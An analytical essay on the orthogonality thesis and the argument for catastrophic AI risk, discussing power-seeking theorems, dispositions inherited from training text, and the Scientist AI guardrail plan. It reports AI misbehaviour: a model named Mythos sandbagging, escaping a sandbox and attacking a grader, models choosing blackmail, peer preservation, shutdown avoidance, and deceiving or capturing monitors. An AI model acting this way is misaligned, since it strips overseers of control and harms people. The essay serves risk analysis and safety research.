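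| No-extra-cost claim | C is above zero for some usable goal | Leave it open, because a cheaper design may exist |
| Buildability claim | No method that people have can produce a highly intelligent agent with some usable goal | Weaken it for goals that the training works against, unless developers can change the training |
| Separation assumption | No single component serves every goal equally well | Count against it for today's language models, to the extent that they distort forecasts or the choice of plans |

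## What each reading does to the argument for catastrophic risk

The argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic for humanity has four steps, and the existence claim supports only the first of them.

1. A highly capable AI system with harmful goals can exist.
2. AI developers may well produce one.
3. It would have reasons to seek power over people.
4. People might fail to stop it.

A goal can be harmful without being hostile. Bostrom supports step 3 with his instrumental convergence thesis, that some things are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. An AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi can calculate more of them with more computers and electricity, and none if someone switches it off or gives it another goal. In some situations, it would therefore calculate the most digits by taking resources that people need and removing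 anyone who might interfere. Even a modest goal may not limit how many resources an AI pursues. An AI whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recheck that there are 32 and that each one meets the specification, as long as it had no better use for the resources.

Other versions of the argument have more steps. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines one by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who makes six claims about the years up to 2070. The first two are that powerful AI agents will become possible and affordable, and that people will have strong incentives to build them. The third is that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. The last three are that some misaligned agents will seek power over people, that their power-seeking will completely disempower humanity, and that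 this will be an existential catastrophe.

The existence claim rebuts the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be good simply because it was intelligent. Yudkowsky names two policy conclusions that depend on it: that people can build a nice AI, and that they can also try and fail, in which case the AI will not decide to be nice anyway.

The existence claim can add little to the argument, as some invented numbers show. Suppose someone is 90% sure of step 1, the existence claim, gives step 2 a probability of 20% if step 1 holds, and gives steps 3 and 4 a probability of 50% each if the earlier steps hold. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 4.5%. Proving the existence claim would raise this only to 5%. But if evidence about training lowered the figure for step 2 from 20% to 2%, the risk would fall to 0.45%, and if it raised the figure to 60%, the risk would rise to 13.5%.

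### From possible to likely

Some critics, including writers in the effective altruism movement, accuse advocates of the risk argument of moving from step 1 to step 2 without justification. These critics say that defenders of the orthogonality thesis claim only that a harmful superintelligence is possible when someone challenges the thesis, but treat it as if it made such a system likely when they discuss risk. Some defenders, they say, even treat intelligence and goals as statistically unrelated, so that an AI's goals would almost certainly be bad for people. The name makes this reading easier, since people often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". But something possible can still be very rare. For example, a surgeon could hate patients, but hardly anyone refuses an operation for that reason.

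Advocates often argue that harmful AI goals are likely, not merely possible, because only a tiny part of the vast range of possible goals is compatible with human welfare. Without some special reason to expect otherwise, they conclude, an AI's goal will fall outside that part. One critic answers that the same reasoning would prove that nobody could make a model that writes grammatical sentences, because almost every setting of a neural network's parameters produces gibberish. Training can find the rare settings that work because it searches for them instead of picking at random.

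This is a good reply to the comparison of sizes, but it does not show that training will produce good goals. Developers can see from a model's output whether its grammar is correct, but it is harder to see whether the model behaves well because it cares about people or because good behaviour earns reward.

The founding papers make more careful claims than the ones critics attack. Armstrong calls his arguments "all theoretical". He writes that in practice a specific team will build the first AIs with specific methods, and will probably aim at a narrow target in the space of goals. He thinks the thesis is mainly a warning to designers that intelligence does not guarantee good goals and that they must work carefully to instil the goals they want. Bostrom concludes only that people "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share values such as benevolence, and accepts that deliberate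 effort might produce one that does.

The charge has some basis, though. Bostrom's forecast that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with humane values goes beyond the existence claim. The forecast was reasonable in 2012, when people often imagined that a programmer would have to write down the AI's goal, because "calculate pi" is much easier to write down than "be humane". But a language model learns from a vast amount of text about how people treat one another and comparatively little about beings that care only for pi, so a language model with humane values may be easier to build than one with a simple goal.

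### Counting reward functions

In 2021, researchers led by Alexander Turner tried to compare goals mathematically. Their theorem, which Thorstad explains in detail, is about agents that move between states and receive a reward in each.

In a simplified case, an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room and stay in whichever of three states it likes best. Take four different rewards and assign them to the four states in every possible order. Shutdown receives the highest reward in a quarter of these orders, so the agent prefers to stay on in the other three-quarters. If the room has 99 states, and there are 100 different rewards to assign, it prefers to stay on in 99% of the orders. The theorem generalises this to cases where one action's options include a copy of another's. At least as many rearrangements of the rewards then favour the first action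 as favour the second. Turner's group concluded that agents would generally avoid shutdown, and conjectured that they would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad objects that rearranging an agent's rewards shows little about what the agent will do, or what it could easily have been like. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If blackmail and murder are added as options, only a quarter of the rearrangements of his values put helping first, but adding those options doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime.

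He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most rearrangements favour entering it, so engineers could make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. Anyone who replies that an intelligent agent would treat these similar states as one concedes that we can't predict what such an agent would do by counting states.

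These objections are strong against any attempt to estimate the probability in step 2 by counting, but they do not refute the conditional claim that an agent that cares above all about pi would have a reason to resist shutdown. Thorstad's separate answer to that claim is that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. For step 3 to lead to catastrophe, an AI must find power useful and also care so little about everything else that it would disempower humanity to get it. Whether it would do so depends on its other values, and therefore on what it acquired in training.

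### If high intelligence ruled out some goals

On the in-principle reading, step 1 is false for some goals, and the effect on the risk depends on which goals those are. Suppose a project is equally likely to produce a system with any of 100 goals, 60 of them safe and 40 harmful, so the chance of a harmful one is 40%. If high intelligence ruled out 30 of the harmful goals, the chance would fall to 10 in 70, or 14%. If it ruled out 30 of the safe goals instead, the chance would rise to 40 in 70, or 57%.

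Heylighen expects the reassuring case. He argues that an agent obsessed with one goal could not cope with the number of possible plans, and he dismisses scenarios of human extinction partly for this reason. But this argument would rule out only single-minded agents. People have the rich mixture of values that he thinks intelligence requires, and some have become dictators. He attributes their ambition to natural selection, which favoured animals that competed for food and status, and says that AI systems lack this drive because developers and users select them for usefulness. That may be true, but it is a claim about how people make AI systems, not about what intelligence requires, so someone who accepts the existence claim can use it too.

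A goal that is impossible for a superintelligence might still be possible for a slightly less intelligent system. If every mind above some threshold became good, a paperclip maximiser that knew this would have a reason to stop improving itself just below the threshold, since a good version of itself would make fewer paperclips. It might already be clever enough to do great harm. Armstrong suggests that a closely linked society of AIs, each below the threshold, could be highly intelligent as a whole and have any goal. The in-principle reading would remove the risk only if intelligence ruled out harmful goals at every level where an AI, or a group of AIs, could cause a catastrophe.

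In the opposite case, friendly goals are the impossible ones. Yudkowsky attributes this possibility to Christiano but cautions that he may not be quoting him correctly. Christiano did not think this was the most likely outcome but gave it a significant probability. A powerful system that retrains parts of itself must check whether each new part still serves its goal, and perhaps it can do this properly only for goals about its sensory data.

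A hospital AI that retrained itself many times could always check whether its monitors reported healthy patients, but it could not check as directly whether the patients were healthy. If errors in the second check accumulated, the AI might end up with the goal of making the monitors report good health. It would then have a reason to take control of the monitors and to prevent people from correcting them. Yudkowsky remarks that such a failure of orthogonality would be bad news for alignment. It would mean that developers, however careful, could not produce a powerful AI with a stable wish to help people.

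### A superintelligence that has to be good

Even in the reassuring case, superintelligence would be uncontrollable, as Armstrong pointed out in a short blog post, *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence* (2012). If every superintelligence must end up following the true moral code, its creators cannot stop it from doing so. He aimed the point at philosophers who believe that intelligence leads to morality and also doubt that AI could be very powerful.

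Armstrong developed the argument in his later paper. Anyone who thinks that no superintelligent system could serve a goal G has to believe that every method designers used to stop their AI from abandoning G would fail. For example, designers could have a large committee of human-level AIs, all devoted to G, check everything the superintelligence did, and it would always have to deceive them. Armstrong admits that this is less implausible for a system so far beyond human ability that it could trick any group of overseers.

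Several readers of the post replied that believers in an inevitable moral code would welcome the conclusion, because they want a superintelligence that does what is right, and one that nobody could corrupt would be safer than one that obeyed a tyrant. One reader compared it to a machine that answers questions correctly, and said nobody is alarmed that its makers cannot make it output 1 + 1 = 3 without breaking it. Another said people would still need to control the AI until it reached the true morality, in case it destroyed the Earth first.

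Wei Dai, another commenter, suggested that only the buildability claim might be false, because every practical way to make a superintelligence might restrict its goals. The argument does not exclude this. Armstrong did not claim that his argument was strong. It works best as a warning to anyone who finds the in-principle reading comforting. If high intelligence fixes an agent's goals, people need to be right about which goals these are, because they will not be able to change them.

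### The human norms in the training text

On the practical reading, step 1 stands and the argument depends on step 2. Inherited dispositions matter to step 2 because they affect which goals developers are likely to produce, and several writers think these dispositions make harmful goals less likely.

The Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *Alignment By Default?* accepts the orthogonality thesis in the abstract but calls it misleading for systems that learn from human text. To predict such text well, a model has to learn that a promise binds the speaker, that an accusation needs a response, and that someone making an excuse accepts a standard but asks for an exception. The essay calls the result a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do and what they consider reasonable. Because post-training selects from this prior rather than creating values from nothing, the essay concludes that we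 should expect partial alignment by default.

The essay cites a March 2026 study that used language models to predict people's decisions in strategic games. When a game had several rounds, so that players could reward or punish each other's earlier moves, base models predicted people better than post-trained models by a ratio of nearly ten to one. Post-trained models did better when the game had only one round. This is good evidence that pre-training teaches a model a great deal about how people treat one another. It is weaker evidence that the model will treat people well, because a swindler needs the same knowledge. The essay also raises this objection, noting that being able to play both a saint and a villain doesn't make an actor a saint.

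Thorstad also thinks that learning from text makes extreme misalignment less likely. He cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligence that has the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours to test treatments on them. Thorstad gave an older model, GPT-4o, the same goal and asked if it would consider doing this. It refused and explained that its aim would be to save lives, not to create needless harm. He makes a similar point about a simple agent that learned to open chests with keys. In an environment with many keys, the agent collected keys and ignored the chests, whereas a language model can explain why that would be a mistake.

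These conversations show that a modern AI need not misunderstand its instructions as crudely as the AIs in older thought experiments did, but they do not settle what it would do. The models that Kutasov and colleagues studied also behaved well in conversation, but sometimes chose blackmail when they could act through tools. An AI that cared only about curing cancer quickly could know exactly why people object to its plan and give the reassuring answer for that reason.

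The Cosmos Institute also points out that models have become far more capable without any of them causing a catastrophe by pursuing a goal of its own. Their failures look familiar, such as bluffing, cutting corners, flattering users and concealing mistakes. But systems too weak to cause a catastrophe would have the same record whatever their goals, and the institute acknowledges in its essay that the serious failures may not have happened yet.

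The essay does better in naming findings that would count against it. If post-training could align a system trained on no human material as easily as it aligns a language model, human text would contribute little to alignment. Nobody seems to have made that comparison.

### What else comes with the text

Human text also describes lying, revenge and the pursuit of power. The Cosmos Institute says that models "inherit all of us", not only the best. Its main example is Mythos, a model that Anthropic described in April 2026. In tests, Mythos apparently did worse than it could on one evaluation to look less suspicious. It broke out of a restricted computing environment and posted details of how it had done so on obscure public websites. When another model rejected its work on a programming task, Mythos tried to attack the grader.

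The essay interprets this as the behaviour of a desperate professional rather than an alien mind with a secret plan. It cites Anthropic research on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which strengthening an internal pattern associated with desperation made the model more likely to use blackmail in a test. Anthropic traces such patterns largely to pre-training.

This explanation may be correct, but it is only partly reassuring. Mythos could also find unknown security flaws in much of the software that people use every day. A desperate employee with that ability, working at machine speed in thousands of copies, would be dangerous even without an alien goal such as maximizing paperclips. Step 3 requires only that the system has a goal people might keep it from reaching, such as a good evaluation, and has learned that concealment works.

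Some inherited tendencies do not serve the user's task. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of peer preservation, in which an AI breaks safety rules to protect other AIs. This helps no user and puts the AI itself at risk, so it is easier to explain as an imitation of human loyalty than as a means to the user's goal.

Stories about AI are another source of inherited dispositions. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* cites a finding by Anthropic that training a model on text that mentions undesirable behaviour makes it more likely to reproduce that behaviour. The experiment by Tice and colleagues only partly supports this. Adding stories of misaligned AI had little effect, but adding text about well-behaved AIs made a model choose misaligned actions much less often, which suggests that ordinary web text is not a safe default.

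Inherited dispositions can also make it harder for developers to give an AI the goals they choose. Suppose a company wants a model to accept replacement by a newer version in every situation. If the model has learned from its training text that characters fight for survival, the company has to overcome that lesson wherever the model acts, not only in conversation. Good dispositions are also hard to change, which would hinder someone who wanted to make a kind model cruel. But that person's task is easier than the company's, because they need to bring out only one dangerous tendency, while the company must deal with all of them. The Cosmos Institute notes that surprisingly little data is enough to remove the effects of post-training.

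Heylighen dismisses the risk of extinction but accepts that harmless ends can lead to harmful means. An AI that wanted to save its user's job might search for compromising information about the user's boss and use it for blackmail. He expects guardrails to prevent obvious cases. He also doubts step 4, because most important decisions involve people, markets and ecosystems, which are so unpredictable that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. That is a reason to doubt that an AI could foresee everything, but a system that can break into most computers could do great damage without predicting next year's elections.

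### A safety plan that needs a trustworthy predictor

Doubts about neutral predictors also affect plans to reduce the risk. The clearest case is Scientist AI, a research programme led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at his nonprofit, LawZero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed it as an alternative to the AI agents that leading companies are building. The system would combine a world model, which produces theories to explain observations, with a second part that uses those theories to answer questions. It would explain the world without acting in it. People could use it for research and as a guardrail that estimates how much harm an AI agent's next action would do and blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

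The Scientist AI plan depends on the difference between predicting agents and being one. Bengio and colleagues say an honest predictor can forecast other agents' lies and plans, and even the effects of its own answers, without choosing any answer for its effects. Ordinary language models do not reliably separate predicting an agent from acting as one, because they learn to produce the text that a scheming person would write. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) warns that systems that learn by imitating people can become goal-directed without anyone intending it. Scientist AI would treat a person's expression of a goal as evidence to explain instead of imitating it.

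The dispositions of today's language models are part of the reason for attempting Scientist AI, not evidence that it is impossible. They do show how much work is left, because developers do not yet know how to make the kind of predictor the plan requires.

One requirement is consistency. Suppose that an AI agent wants to install a software update, and the guardrail blocks anything with more than a 10% chance of causing a serious failure. When someone asks the predictor directly, it puts the chance at 3%. It also says that the update has a 20% chance of containing a flaw, and that a serious failure has a 50% chance if there is a flaw and a 5% chance if there is not. These answers imply a chance of

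0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14, or 14%.

The guardrail would allow the update after the direct question and block it after the detailed ones, so whoever chose the question would in effect decide whether the update went ahead. *Latent Coherence* (2026) explains that Scientist AI's training would penalise such inconsistencies, whereas today's leading language models are not trained this way. But a predictor could be consistent and still underestimate a danger.

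Bengio argues that dangerous underestimates of harm are unlikely because dangerous predictors are rare. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) says that predictors with goals of their own occupy an exponentially small part of the space of predictors. Bengio and colleagues formalized this argument the following year. To cause serious harm despite a guardrail, a predictor would have to underestimate the harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They prove that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor if such coordinated patterns are rare at the start and training does not directly reward them.

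Suppose a harmful plan can get past the guardrail only if the predictor underestimates the answers to 30 separate questions. If each answer is as likely to be too high as too low, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 30 are too low is 1 in 2^30, or about one in a billion. But if all 30 questions are about the same chemical, and the training text understates its dangers, that one slant could make every answer too low. The chance that all 30 are too low would then be close to the chance that the text has that slant.

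Thorstad's objection to counting reward functions is also relevant here, because a kind of predictor can be rare among all possible predictors and still be a likely result of training on a particular set of texts. Bengio and colleagues avoid the simplest form of the mistake, which is to infer that rare predictors are unlikely, by stating their assumptions about training explicitly. Their formal guarantee still depends on an unfinished method of relabelling the training data, which is meant to deal with slanted text.

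In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that developers could use the same mathematics to build an agent on top of the honest predictor and keep similar guarantees. Wiblin, the interviewer, reports that critics think the approach would be less solid in practice than in theory, and that it may arrive too late to matter because the leading companies are advancing quickly and matching them is very expensive.

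### Two hundred systems with one inheritance

Even if inherited human norms make each system much safer, the effect on the overall risk depends on whether systems fail separately or together. Suppose there are 200 powerful AI systems, and inherited norms reduce each one's chance of having harmful goals from 5% to 0.5%.

If the systems are independent, the chance that at least one has harmful goals is 1 − 0.95^200 without the norms, or more than 99.99%. With the norms, each system is ten times less likely to have harmful goals, but the chance that at least one does is still 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. If all 200 share the same disposition, they are either all safe or all harmful, so the chance of any harmful system with the norms is only 0.5%.

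The table also includes an intermediate case, in which the systems belong to five families of 40 and only members of the same family share a disposition. In every row, each system has a 0.5% chance of having harmful goals.

| How the systems are related | Chance of at least one harmful system | Average number of harmful systems | Chance that all 200 are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 63% | 1 | Practically zero |
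| Five independent families of 40 | 2.5% | 1 | Practically zero |
| All share one disposition | 0.5% | 1 | 0.5% |

Full independence is hard to believe. Developers train their models on much of the same web text and use similar post-training methods. Many products are versions of a single base model, and text written by one company's model can end up in another's training data. Models from across the industry made harmful choices, such as blackmail, in fictional dilemmas. But the three models that Maiya and colleagues studied expressed only partly similar traits before character training. Stylistic traits are a poor guide to harmful goals, so this finding does not show which row of the table is closest to the truth.

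The average number of harmful systems is the same in every row, so correlation concentrates the danger rather than removing it. If one system out of 200 has harmful goals, the other 199 can help people detect and stop it, and step 4 of the risk argument may well fail. If all 200 have harmful goals, the systems meant to monitor the others would share their fault, and people would have no trustworthy AI to help them. A tendency towards peer preservation would make these systems even worse monitors.

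One advantage of a shared disposition is that a thorough examination of one system is informative about all of them. But the disposition may stay hidden until a particular situation arises, such as the first credible threat to replace the systems. If that threat reached all 200 in the same week, the first failure would give people very little warning of the rest.
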